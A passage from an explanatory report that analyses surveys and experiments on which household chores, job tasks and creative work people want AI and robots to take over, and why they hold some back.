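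Cost was also the most common worry in YouGov's poll, at 60%, followed by reliability and performance (49%), privacy and data security (48%) and the safety of family members (43%). A robot that breaks plates or needs constant attention saves its owner less work. Even a robot that washes every plate perfectly could leave its owner uneasy about having a camera in the kitchen.

### What older people might refuse

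Older people are the least interested in household robots, though they might seem to have the most to gain from them. In a YouGov survey, 26% of people aged 55 and over said they were interested in one, compared with 52% of adults under 35. The survey doesn't show how much of this difference comes from price, distrust of the technology, or having managed the house for decades without a robot.

Support for a robot that helps care for elderly people or children was 55%, more than 30 points below support for laundry and dishes. If only interested respondents answered, that is about a fifth of all adults. Care is more complex than these chores, as YouGov notes, and mistakes can hurt someone. People who need help getting out of bed have to trust the machine with their bodies, and they may want the company of the person who would otherwise help them.

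People who need physical help do not always want a machine to take over completely. In research on robots that feed people with motor limitations, users preferred to control some parts of the meal themselves. For them, a robot that guides the spoon but lets them choose the next bite may be better than one that does everything, even if choosing takes more effort.

The BEHAVIOR-1K survey provides little evidence about which chores older or disabled people want robots to do. Its respondents clustered between the ages of 30 and 40, and fewer than 6% reported a disability. Li and colleagues suggest separate surveys of older and disabled people, who researchers often assume will benefit from household robots. Cleaning may well top their lists too, but a person who can no longer carry laundry downstairs wants help for a different reason than one who finds it boring, and the survey's averages don't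 separate those reasons.

### Dull tasks with expensive mistakes

People don't seem to want AI to take over every task that bores them. In March 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,500 American adults about a list of tasks, and taxes, Maciejewska's own example, were among those they were less comfortable giving to AI.

According to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), Americans are comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks that affect them less directly, such as proofreading and searching online. They are less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. These opinions differed only slightly by age, unlike interest in household robots, so older people's lower interest in robots may have more to do with having a machine in the home than with AI in general.

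Proofreading and tax returns differ in how much harm an undetected mistake can do. Anyone can see a streak on a floor and fix it in a minute, but a wrong figure on a tax return can go unnoticed until the authorities find it, and the person who signed the return is responsible. A sensible person may therefore keep a task they strongly dislike, or give it to an accountant, rather than leave it to a machine.

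BEHAVIOR-1K asked how much people wanted a robot to do something, and many of them probably imagined a robot that would do it properly. CBS News and YouGov instead asked what people would be comfortable with, which invites them to think about mistakes. Someone can be uneasy about an AI filing their taxes today and still very much want one that always got them right. So although the poll is good evidence that people don't trust AI with their returns, it is poor evidence that they like doing them.

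Even so, 19% of the 1,200 filers in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026) had used AI to help prepare their tax return, and 11% had done so for the first time that year. That help can be as little as explaining a deduction, which leaves the filer in charge.

A similar split between advice and action appears in how people manage money. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) found that 14% of adults had used AI to research financial topics, while 5% had made a specific investment based on what they learned from it. Some of those who only did research may have had no money to invest. But research is also less risky than investing, because people can check what they find before putting money at stake.

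The risk of a harmful mistake doesn't explain every refusal to use AI. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 52% of respondents would not consider having AI write an email to someone, compared with 42% who would not consider using it for health advice, where an error could do more harm.

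## Which parts of their jobs workers want to hand over

People keep the time they save by automating chores at home, but time saved at work belongs to the employer, who may fill it with better or duller tasks or may decide that the firm needs fewer people. A survey about automating paid work therefore needs to cover workers' fear for their income as well as their boredom and enjoyment.

Between January and May 2025, Stanford University researchers asked 1,500 American workers which tasks in their own jobs they would give to AI. They also asked 52 AI experts how far AI could already do those tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting database, WORKBank.

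### How the survey worked

Shao and colleagues took their tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides 923 occupations into 18,796 tasks. Because they were interested in AI agents that use software but can't do physical work, they had a language model pick out the occupations that mainly involve computers and the tasks that a person could finish on one. They also dropped tasks that people do less than once a month, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. WORKBank therefore can't show whether workers want to hand over physical tasks, such as lifting boxes in a warehouse.

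Of the 1,678 participants, 1,060 came from Prolific, an online panel whose members answer surveys for money. Another 184 came from the freelance marketplace Upwork, and the rest came through LinkedIn and flyers. The team kept only occupations with at least ten participants, which reduced the database to 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks. These workers were spread across sectors much like the US workforce, but they tended to be younger. People who join online panels are probably also more comfortable with software than their colleagues.

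Each participant first answered five questions about their work aloud, ending with how they imagined using AI in it. They then saw tasks from their own occupation and skipped any they had never done. For each remaining task, they rated how much they would worry about being replaced if an AI could do it completely, and how much they enjoyed doing it, leaving salary aside. After giving both ratings, they answered the question "how much do you want an AI to do it for you?", supposing an AI could do the whole task. The possible answers were 1 (not at all), 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately), 4 (a lot) and 5 (entirely).

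This order made people think about what they might lose before they answered. It may also have strengthened the link between enjoying a task and not wanting it automated, because someone who has just said they love a task may feel they ought to keep it.

The experts were doctoral students, academics and engineers who had worked on AI agents. At least two of them rated each task for how far AI could do it at the time. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

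### What workers would give up and what they would keep

The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude to automation. About 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. Because 3 means "moderately" rather than "neutral", workers did not reject automation outright for the other 53.9%. If a task averages 2.5, workers would, on the whole, like AI to take it over to some extent.

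Workers who answered 3 or higher could tick several reasons for wanting a task automated. They said automation would free time for higher-value work in 69.4% of cases, that the task was repetitive or tedious in 46.6%, that quality would improve in 46.6%, and that the task was stressful in 25.5%. The most common reason is partly a hope about how the employer will use the saved time. The copywriter who went from drafting to editing AI output, for example, did not get better work.

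The table shows some of the tasks that came in the top or bottom 20 for automation desire.

| Task | Occupation | Average desire |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments with clients | Tax preparers | 5.00 |
| Keeping files of information about emergency calls | Public safety telecommunicators | 4.67 |
| Adjusting pay to correct earlier errors | Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 4.60 |
| Calculating revenue, sales and expenses | Online merchants | 4.40 |
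| Using analytic methods to understand or predict logistics | Logistics analysts | 4.33 |
| Creating designs and sample layouts | Graphic designers | 1.78 |
| Preparing or examining accounting records | Accountants and auditors | 1.75 |
| Writing stories, articles or newsletters | Editors | 1.60 |
| Contacting vendors about available materials | Logistics analysts | 1.50 |
| Tracing lost baggage for customers | Ticket agents and travel clerks | 1.50 |

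Record-keeping dominates the 20 tasks workers most want automated. Ten of the 20 they least want automated belong to editors, graphic designers, video game designers, and film producers and directors, roughly as Maciejewska would have predicted. But ticket agents are just as unwilling to hand over the search for lost luggage, which isn't expressive work. It does involve dealing with upset customers, and logistics analysts likewise wanted to keep contact with vendors while handing over the analysis.

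Workers in different jobs can also differ on whether they want to hand over similar tasks. Online merchants want AI to do their sums, a chore that gets in the way of selling, while accountants want to keep their accounting work, which is their profession and source of income.

Any single task's place in the ranking is uncertain because few people rated each task. The survey produced 7,016 ratings before the team removed the smaller occupations, so each task got at most about eight on average. Three people answering 5, 5 and 4 would produce an average of 4.67. Shao and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. Only about 5% of the remaining variation was between tasks, and most of the rest was disagreement among people rating the same task. With eight ratings per task, less than a third of the variation in the task averages would then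 reflect differences between the tasks.

When the team repeated the analysis on 238 tasks, the share of variation that came from differences between tasks rose to about 40%. A rise was almost guaranteed, because they had chosen these tasks for having strong agreement among workers and unusually high or low averages.

Figures that pool many tasks are more reliable. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, compared with 46.1% overall. The interviews may partly explain this. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive and perhaps help sort through the pictures from a shoot, but added, "No content creation." Another said they would never use AI to replace artists, though they might have it summarize their tasks.

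### Enjoyment and fear of losing the job

Workers tended to be less keen to hand over tasks that they enjoyed or that they thought their job depended on. Across all the tasks, the desire for automation had a rank correlation of −0.28 with enjoyment and −0.22 with worry about being replaced. Enjoyment therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranking of tasks, and worry for about 5%. The link with enjoyment is about as modest as the one with happiness in the study of household robots (−0.36), although here the same people rated both their enjoyment and their wish for automation.

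The formula for delegating leaves out lost wages, which workers are bound to consider. Someone may say they want to keep entering data because it pays the rent, even though they would give it up at once if their income were safe. The survey understates how much such people dislike the task, although it may accurately reflect what they would tell a manager. Shao and colleagues add that some workers may have hidden their real opinions because they were worried about job security or surveillance.

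Few participants brought up job loss without being asked about it. When asked how they imagined using AI, 28.0% expressed fear or another negative feeling. Of these, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23.0% feared losing their job, and 16.3% felt that it lacked human qualities. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article from the university's AI institute, gives these percentages as if they applied to all 1,500 workers, but only about 13% of all participants brought up reliability and about 6% job loss. The other 94% may not have felt secure, since the question was about using AI and not about being replaced by it.

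### The Human Agency Scale

Workers also rated how much they would have to be involved if AI assisted with each task. The Human Agency Scale has five levels:

- H1: the AI handles the task entirely by itself.
- H2: the AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task successfully.
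- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The first two levels suit automation and the other three suit augmentation. Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not inherently better.

H3, an equal partnership with AI, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Stanford HAI mistakenly reports this figure as the share of respondents who wanted an equal partnership. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5, but their views varied. One was "resistant" to using AI and would at most let it check basic grammar, then verify every suggestion. Another, with more than ten years of experience, hoped to use it more for proofreading within a couple of months.

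The survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", though Shao and colleagues call the answers the levels that workers desire. An accountant who thinks AI needs constant supervision may still prefer that it work alone. The popularity of H3 therefore partly reflects what workers think AI can do, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that they want a partner for its own sake.

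The experts used the same scale to rate how much human involvement each task required at the time. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks, workers chose a higher level for 47.5%, and experts chose a higher level for about a quarter. The workers' level was two steps higher than the experts' for 16.4% of tasks, according to the Stanford SALT Lab's project website, *Future of Work with AI Agents*.

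Financial examiners, who check whether banks follow the rules, mostly chose H4 for their tasks, while the experts mostly chose H1. The examiners may be defending their jobs, but they also know what can go wrong in an examination, and the experts knew AI agents, not bank regulation. The experts also misjudged how AI would develop. They rated only two occupations mainly H5, and one was mathematics, where later progress in AI has made their rating out of date.

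### Four zones of desire and capability

Shao and colleagues next combined the workers' automation desire with the experts' ratings of what AI could do, which gave four zones.

| Zone | Workers' desire | AI capability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

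The two "high desire" zones must include some tasks with average ratings at or below the midpoint of 3, because they contain 55.8% of the tasks and only 46.1% averaged above 3.

Workers' desire to have a task automated correlated only weakly (0.17) with AI's ability to do it. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because averages based on so few ratings tend to weaken it. Still, nearly a third of the tasks were ones that workers would rather keep even though AI could already do them fairly well. These Red Light tasks are the closest parallel in paid work to Maciejewska's complaint.

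Shao and colleagues looked at companies backed by Y Combinator, a large American start-up programme, to see where investment was going. They used a language model to identify 1,723 AI companies among the 5,156 and match each one to the tasks of its likely customers. Of these matches, 41.0% fell in the two zones where workers' desire for automation is low, which they describe as a critical mismatch.

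But those two zones contain 44.2% of all the tasks. If the companies had chosen tasks at random, about 44% of the matches would have landed there, slightly more than did. The team found no significant difference between the zones in the number of companies per task. This suggests that founders pay little attention to what workers want, not that they favour unwanted automation. A match means only that the people who do a task are among a company's main intended users, so a company that sells layout software to graphic designers could count as a Red Light company even if its product leaves the designing to them.

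The capability ratings date from early 2025 and have become outdated faster than the rest of WORKBank. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks that WORKBank's workers had rated above 3. For reporters, one such task is checking facts against reference materials. The agent gets a folder of documents, some of which may contradict each other, and has to produce a finished piece of work. It earns credit for a line of reasoning only if every step is right.

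Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, scored 21.9% on the harder half of *JobBench*. The best model tested in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%, and stronger models have come out since. Tasks are therefore probably moving from the R&D Opportunity zone to the Green Light zone. Others are probably also moving from Low Priority to Red Light, but *JobBench* can't show how fast because it leaves out the tasks that workers want to keep.

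### Tasks that feel pointless

A worker can dislike a task and still think it matters, as a nurse might with a difficult conversation. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) measured a different reason for wanting to be rid of a task, that it seems pointless. They took the idea from the anthropologist David Graeber, who argued that many people hold "bullshit jobs" they themselves consider meaningless, and applied it to single tasks.

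They recruited 202 American workers through Prolific and collected 620 ratings of 171 tasks that the workers knew well. For each task, people rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that:

- the task feels pointless;
- nothing important would change if they stopped doing it;
- it does not contribute to their organization's goals;
- they would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field;
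- they do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or keep up appearances.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so Ghia and colleagues combined their answers to all five into a single score. Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents scored high, while planning fundraising events scored low. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful.

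The workers then rated how much they wanted each task automated, using WORKBank's five-point scale. Each standard deviation increase in a task's pointlessness score was associated with a 0.39-point increase in automation desire (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). Automation desire would therefore be about 0.8 points higher for a task that feels clearly pointless (one standard deviation above average) than for one that feels clearly worthwhile (one below). That difference is a little less than the step from "moderately" to "a lot". Workers also thought that more pointless tasks needed less human involvement, with ratings on the Human Agency Scale falling by 0.22 points per standard deviation.

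The statistical model adjusts for which task is being rated, so the 0.39 mainly reflects differences between people who do the same task. If two loan officers process the same kind of application, the one who sees less point in it tends to be more eager to hand it over. This fits WORKBank's finding that most of the variation is between people. The result does not prove that seeing a task as pointless makes people want it automated, because being fed up with a job could lead someone both to rate the task as pointless and to say they want it automated.

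In the formula for delegating, the value of a is small for a task that feels pointless, because the worker sees little to lose if the result gets worse. That judgement can be wrong. A missing vital sign may matter a great deal to the next doctor, and Ghia and colleagues note that tasks that feel meaningless can still be important for compliance or accountability. The patient or the employer may put a much higher value on a than the worker does.

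In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked what appears to be the same group of workers how they experience the tasks most exposed to AI. They estimated exposure from patents. Workers associated the most exposed tasks more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and less exposed tasks more with relationships and meeting people in person. So the tasks workers most want to hand over are not necessarily the ones AI will reach first.

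### Later surveys

Stanford HAI said in July 2025 that researchers would have to keep updating this work as AI advanced. On the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab had announced several uses of the WORKBank data by May 2026, but no second round of the survey.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating WORKBank. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and covered 289 American adults who had used AI before, mostly recruited through Prolific. Each person read nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Adding one point to these ratings makes them roughly comparable with WORKBank's.

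Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) came out highest, and mental health and emotional support lowest (1.51). Workplace tasks averaged 1.96, which would be 2.96 on WORKBank's scale, very close to the midpoint. We would expect this if workers' wishes had changed little in a year, but the two surveys used different tasks and different people, so comparing them could miss a real change.

Creative work averaged 1.93, almost the same as workplace tasks, whereas WORKBank found a large gap between the arts and other sectors. One likely reason is that Wheeler and colleagues asked AI users in general, while WORKBank asked people who do creative work for a living. An illustrator has more to lose from automation than someone who needs a picture for a party invitation.

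The survey also measured how much people worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do the task. People who worried more wanted slightly less automation. Their desire for it was 0.08 points lower for each point of worry, and 0.47 points higher for each point of trust in the AI. Lubars and Tan also found in 2019, when AI was much less capable, that trust mattered more than enjoyment.

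Within one occupation, a larger survey's findings partly match WORKBank's. In *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 860 software developers at Microsoft in July 2025. Developers wanted help with tedious tasks such as documentation and wanted to limit AI's part in mentoring new colleagues. But they also used AI heavily for coding and testing, the core of their job, and wanted it to get better at both. The survey asked them about support, whereas the accountants who wanted to keep the accounts were asked about handing over the whole task.

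*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examined how much independence 448 developers, apparently from the same survey, would allow an AI. Most would let it produce work as long as they approved the result. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf, and those who identified with a task were less willing to let it make the decisions. Developers were more willing to let AI decide when a task was mentally demanding, whereas effort made no significant difference in Lubars and Tan's survey.

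## What writers and artists hand over and what they keep

WORKBank's arts and media workers wanted to keep most of their tasks, but many people in creative jobs use AI for some parts of a piece and not others. A novel takes research, ideas, a first draft, revision, technical finishing, publicity and administration. Making a single book or song involves both the art and the drudgery that Maciejewska separated.

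### From research to publicity

Novelists object least to using AI to look up facts. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports a survey of 258 published British novelists that Clementine Collett ran between February and May 2025. About 20% used AI to find information, and 30% felt "extremely negative" about using it that way. Self-published authors seem to do it more. The book-promotion service BookBub surveyed 1,229 authors in 2025, most of them self-published. About 36% of the whole sample used AI for research, or 81% of those who used AI at all.

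Many writers also ask AI for ideas, a practice that Tokarczuk's critics objected to and that is harder to reconcile with a wish to keep creative work. *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) surveyed 1,190 writing professionals, including journalists, ghostwriters and marketers, and analysed 291 fiction authors separately. Among those who used AI, 68% of the professionals and 82% of the fiction authors brainstormed with it. The writer still decides which ideas to pursue, and one of BookBub's authors explained that AI's suggestions are rarely usable but often suggest a new direction.

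In Bernoff's survey, 63% of the professionals who used AI had it draft text that they then edited. The share ranged from 71% of content marketers to 48% of journalists. Only 7% of AI users, or about 4% of all the writing professionals surveyed, published AI text without significant editing. Bernoff presents the 7% as a share of all writing professionals, but the question covered only the 61% who used AI at least sometimes.

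Novelists are much more hostile to AI drafts. In the Cambridge survey, 97% felt extremely negative about AI writing whole novels, and 87% about it writing short sections. Self-published authors are again more willing. Holloway's *BookBub Survey Finds Indie Authors Divided on AI Use* reports that more than half of BookBub's respondents used AI for writing. That must mean more than half of the AI users, since only 45% of the sample used AI. "Writing" could also mean anything from a blurb to a chapter.

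Writers disagree most about revision. Of Bernoff's AI users, 51% asked it to find flaws and inconsistencies in their work. But only about 8% of the Cambridge novelists used it to edit their own text, and 43% felt extremely negative about doing so, because many consider editing deeply creative. Copy editors were the least likely of Bernoff's professions to use AI at all (33%). Similarly, some accountants in WORKBank wanted to keep doing the accounts themselves.

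Music provides the best evidence on technical finishing. Water & Music's *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) surveyed 1,525 musicians, and 71% of those who used AI used it for stem separation, which splits a finished recording into parts such as vocals and drums. Of the same group, 32% used it for mixing and mastering (balancing the parts and preparing the track for release), 24% for full songs and 22% for lyrics. In another survey, by the audio company Sonarworks and the magazine Sound On Sound, 58% of 1,194 music creators used AI to clean up audio and 21% used composition tools. Inglis (2026), in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, concludes from the Sonarworks survey that producers are most willing to use AI for tasks they consider technical. Writers have technical tasks too, and one of Bernoff's fiction authors most liked using ChatGPT to turn photos of handwritten notebook pages into editable text.

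Publicity and administration are the stages most like Maciejewska's taxes. Creating marketing material was among the top uses of AI for BookBub's authors, and many were glad to be rid of a task they disliked. GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), from the organizers of the Game Developers Conference, covers more than 2,300 people who work in games. Of the 36% who used generative AI at work, 47% used it for emails, scheduling and other daily tasks, and 35% for prototypes. Only 19% used it to generate assets, and 5% for player-facing features. An audio director in New York said that none of the AI material at their studio reaches players.

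However, when creative people say they keep the creative part, they often mean their own, and the publicity work they hand over to AI can be another person's art. Almost half of BookBub's AI users made cover art with it, according to Holloway. A novelist who insists on writing every sentence may see the cover as a chore, but it is expressive work for the illustrator who would otherwise have painted it.

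### How far the surveys agree

The music-sampling company Tracklib surveyed 1,734 producers for *Music Producers & AI 2025* (2025), and 82% opposed generating full songs from text prompts. The table compares how many people in each survey use AI and how many of those users have it produce some of the work itself.

| Survey | Who answered | Use AI | AI users who have it produce the work |
|---|---|---|---|
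| University of Cambridge | 258 UK novelists | 33% | Not reported |
| BookBub | 1,229 mostly self-published authors | 45% | Over half, for "writing" |
| Bernoff | 1,190 writing professionals | 61% | 63% for text they edit, 7% for text they barely edit |
| Bernoff | 291 fiction authors | 42% | 11% for text they barely edit |
| GDC | Over 2,300 game workers | 36% | 19% for assets |
| Water & Music | 1,525 musicians | 67% | 24% for full songs |
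| Tracklib | 1,734 music producers | 32% | 6% at most for full songs |

The overall shares depend heavily on who each survey reached. Water & Music ran its survey for Moises, which makes AI tools for musicians, and about 80% of respondents were Moises users or followers. Tracklib recruited from its social media followers. This difference in recruitment alone could explain why one survey found twice as much AI use as the other. Among the novelists, 90% had publishers, whereas most of BookBub's authors had to arrange their own covers, editing and advertising, and so had more tasks to hand over.

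The order of the tasks is more trustworthy. Stem separation ranked first and generating full songs ranked far behind in both music surveys, although the firms behind them have different interests. Writers likewise use AI much more often for research and ideas than for text they publish unedited.

Illustrators' preferences are harder to determine because the figures are older and mostly about lost work. In a 2024 survey of 787 members of the Society of Authors, a British trade organization, a quarter of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, according to WritersServices. In the games survey, 64% of visual and technical artists thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, compared with 52% of all respondents.

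### Anthropic's interviews

Percentages like these don't show who makes the decisions when a person and a machine work together. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, interviewed 125 creative professionals about this. It recruited them through crowdworker platforms, where people do small paid jobs, but each had another main occupation. Writers and authors made up 48% of the group and visual artists 21%, and the rest included filmmakers, designers, musicians and craft workers. Claude conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Researchers analysed the transcripts with the help of AI, which also counted how many people raised each theme.

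Of the 125, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved the quality of their work. A photographer had cut delivery time for pictures from 12 weeks to about 3 by having AI do the routine editing. A social media manager was less stressed and had more time for filming and editing, the parts of the job they liked best.

All 125 participants said they wanted to remain in control of what they made, but many described moments when AI made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control. Others kept more control. A gamebook writer had rarely felt that the AI was driving the creative decisions and called the collaboration mostly an illusion. Both the artist and the gamebook writer could truthfully say that they approve everything before it goes out, so a person can have control in that sense and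 still contribute less than half of the ideas.

An obvious weakness of the study is that an AI company used its own product to interview people about AI. People who detest AI are unlikely to sit through an interview with one, and Anthropic acknowledges that the recruitment and the interviewer may have affected the answers. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about creative workers in general, especially since only a third of the Cambridge novelists use AI at all. The admissions about control are more believable because they embarrassed the people who made them and did not flatter the product.

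Embarrassment may also distort the other surveys. In the interviews, 70% of people mentioned trying to manage how their peers judged their use of AI, including a map artist who did not want the stigma attached to their business. Of the AI users BookBub surveyed, 74% do not tell their readers they use it. Embarrassment should distort anonymous surveys less than interviews, but some people probably understate their use even there.

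### People who want help to create

Maciejewska could already draw and write, but many people can't do everything their idea requires, and AI may let them finish a piece they otherwise couldn't. A solo game developer in Germany told GDC that using AI was acceptable for anything too big for one person and a few freelancers, because not making the game would be worse.

Money is the obstacle for some writers and time for others. One of BookBub's authors would have liked to be "a purist" about images and editing but could not yet afford to pay people for either. A novelist in Bernoff's survey had ideas for at least 60 books and, at a human pace, finished one a year. Musicians who lack a skill often use AI to acquire it. In the Water & Music survey, 44% of AI users had used it for practice, 40% had used it to generate backing tracks, and 40% said it had helped them learn more songs. These musicians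 were using AI to play more music themselves, and they may well agree with Maciejewska.

Disability and neurodivergence also affect what people hand over to AI and what others accept. A neurodivergent marketing consultant who answered the games survey uses AI to divide big ideas into small tasks, which they struggle to do. Collett (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, reports that people in British publishing feared the use of AI within the creative process but made an exception where access needs require it. That exception is hard to limit. A person who cannot hold a pen clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the exception covers a writer who has ideas faster than they can organize them, as one of Bernoff's fiction authors described.

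Other people enjoy directing the machine. One BookBub author wrote, "I'm the director. I'm the storyteller," and another said their creative process had exploded with new ideas. In the formula for delegating, their process value comes more from inventing, choosing and rejecting than from composing sentences, so they can hand over much of the drafting without losing what they like about the work. A poet who likes finding the rhyme would lose that pleasure by handing over the drafting.

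The novelist Stephen May, quoted in the Cambridge report, worries that AI will take the necessary "friction" and "pain" out of a first draft and make the finished book worse. He may be right about writers who would have struggled through the draft anyway, but without AI, someone who would never have finished a draft would have no book at all.

It is difficult to say how many people AI has brought into creative work for this reason, because the number of books published doesn't show whether their authors wanted to express themselves or make money. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran AI-detection software on ebooks sold by Amazon. In the categories where they tracked individual authors, more than 40% of the 2023–2025 books by newcomers contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published before 2023. Some newcomers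 must be people who finally managed to write their book, but Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, describes a man who is selling 445 books, all written by ChatGPT, and aims to add ten more a week.

### Clients, competitors and prices

Professionals may hand over a task they would rather keep, sometimes because an employer decides for them. Among Bernoff's respondents who worked for companies or larger agencies, 67% had chosen to use AI themselves, while managers had suggested it to 19% and required it of 14%. An artist in Ukraine told GDC, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." Publishers Weekly describes the same problem among book industry workers, as well as people who like using AI but whose employers forbid it.

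Freelancers have more formal freedom but are exposed to competition. A web content writer told Anthropic that AI had raised their output from 2,000 words a day to well over 5,000. If enough competitors did the same and the price per word fell by 60%, the writer with AI would still earn as much per day as before. A colleague who kept writing 2,000 words by hand would lose 60% of their income, and might give up drafting even if they loved it. A solo game developer in Washington State said they cannot compete without using AI to some extent, but they refuse to put any of its output in the game.

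Clients can also stop hiring people altogether. A creative director interviewed by Anthropic no longer pays a product photographer $2,000 a day and said that this gain was another creative's loss. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) reports that publishers increasingly see AI as a cheaper and quicker alternative to ghostwriters, translators and audiobook narrators.

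Of the 806 freelancers and small-agency workers in Bernoff's survey, 45% said AI had reduced demand for their work and 40% said it had reduced their income. Of the Cambridge novelists, 39% had already lost income. Part of this loss was from work outside fiction, because most authors can't live on their novels, so they also depend on work such as copywriting or translation. Novelists may well find copywriting a chore, but it pays for the time to write their novels, so automating copywriting can threaten the work they want to keep.

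In the Water & Music survey, by contrast, 26% of musicians who earn money from music said AI had increased their income, and fewer than 4% said it had reduced it. But most of these respondents were customers of an AI company, a group less likely to include musicians who had lost their livelihood to AI.

Researchers disagree about whether AI books are driving out other authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new ebooks released on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. This is consistent with writers' reports that they rarely publish unedited AI text, since a few prolific producers can release many books. Authors who were active before 2023 have since released more books. Image studies that Reimers and Waldfogel cite found the opposite, including one in which a text-to-image generator reduced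 the output of people already making anime-style art.

The study that Krass summarizes, which covers 14,419 self-published genre books, is gloomier. It found that the cumulative catalogue grew 38-fold between January 2023 and March 2026, while quarterly sales grew 7-fold. This comparison exaggerates the growth in new books, because a running total grows many times over even if authors release books at a steady pace. The better evidence is that revenue per book fell in most genres and that books without AI text lost top sales ranks, especially where AI was most common. Both studies could be right, because established authors may be publishing more books and earning less from each.

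### Losing income and losing the work

Surveys of creative professionals rarely separate the fear of losing income from the wish to do the work, though a secure income would do little to satisfy someone who wants to do the writing themselves.

Comparing hobbyists with professionals partly tests whether money is the main reason for reluctance to use AI, since hobbyists have no income from their art to protect. If it were, hobbyists should be more relaxed about AI. In the Water & Music survey, however, 60% of hobbyists had used AI in the past year, compared with 78% of professionals. Among those who had used it, 57% of hobbyists and 60% of professionals worried about authenticity and artistic integrity. Hobbyists also have less reason to save time, which could explain their lower use of AI but not their similar level of worry.

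The Sonarworks survey found a similar pattern. More of its respondents, over 70% of whom were experienced professionals, worried about a loss of originality (77%) than about losing jobs (42%). The worry about originality may be as much about what listeners will hear as about the respondents' own pleasure in composing.

Many people refuse AI because they think it is unethical, apart from any concern about their own income or enjoyment. Of the BookBub authors who do not use it, 84% hold this view, most often because companies trained it on copyrighted books without paying for them. Some of this resistance might disappear if the training data were licensed, and one author said they would consider a model trained on their own writing or on ethically sourced text. Another would not use AI even if it were ethical, harmless to the environment and no threat to anyone's livelihood, because they did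 not want to give up the joy of writing and what they learned from it.

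## Why people care who writes or makes something

One BookBub author refused even ethical AI because of the joy of writing, but writers have other motives for keeping the work. Some want to call the finished page their own. Others think of themselves as writers and feel that using a machine would make them less so. These motives are hard to separate in surveys because the same people tend to have all of them. In an experiment, researchers can decide who gets help from a machine and who works alone, and can vary one motive at a time.

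### Enjoyment and motivation

Wu and colleagues (Scientific Reports, 2025) ran four experiments in which more than 3,500 people did ordinary office writing, including a Facebook post, an email and a performance review of a subordinate (Fortune, 2025). Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did a second without it, while others did both without it.

*Research*, an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that ChatGPT improved people's work on the first task, making performance reviews longer and more analytical, and emails warmer. But when people moved on to an unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (the wish to do something for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed about the same for people who worked without ChatGPT throughout.

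Wu and colleagues think that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating. People also felt less in control while working with it. Their sense of control recovered when they went back to working alone, but their enjoyment did not. A simpler explanation is that writing an email may seem duller to someone who has just watched a machine produce a performance review in seconds.

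Either way, the result complicates the formula for delegating, which treats each task separately. A person who hands over the newsletter may enjoy the next report less, and the formula doesn't include that loss. However, the experiments measured only the next task, so they can't show whether the boredom lasts. The researchers also chose the tasks, such as writing performance reviews, so the results may not apply to writing people do for pleasure.

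Research on creative writing has similar findings. Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025), in *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, conclude that generative AI improves people's performance but makes the experience worse. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that giving people a passive role in the early creative stages can reduce their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that stronger writers may be affected more. That would help explain why so many writers ask AI for ideas but insist on choosing among them themselves.

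### Effort and ownership

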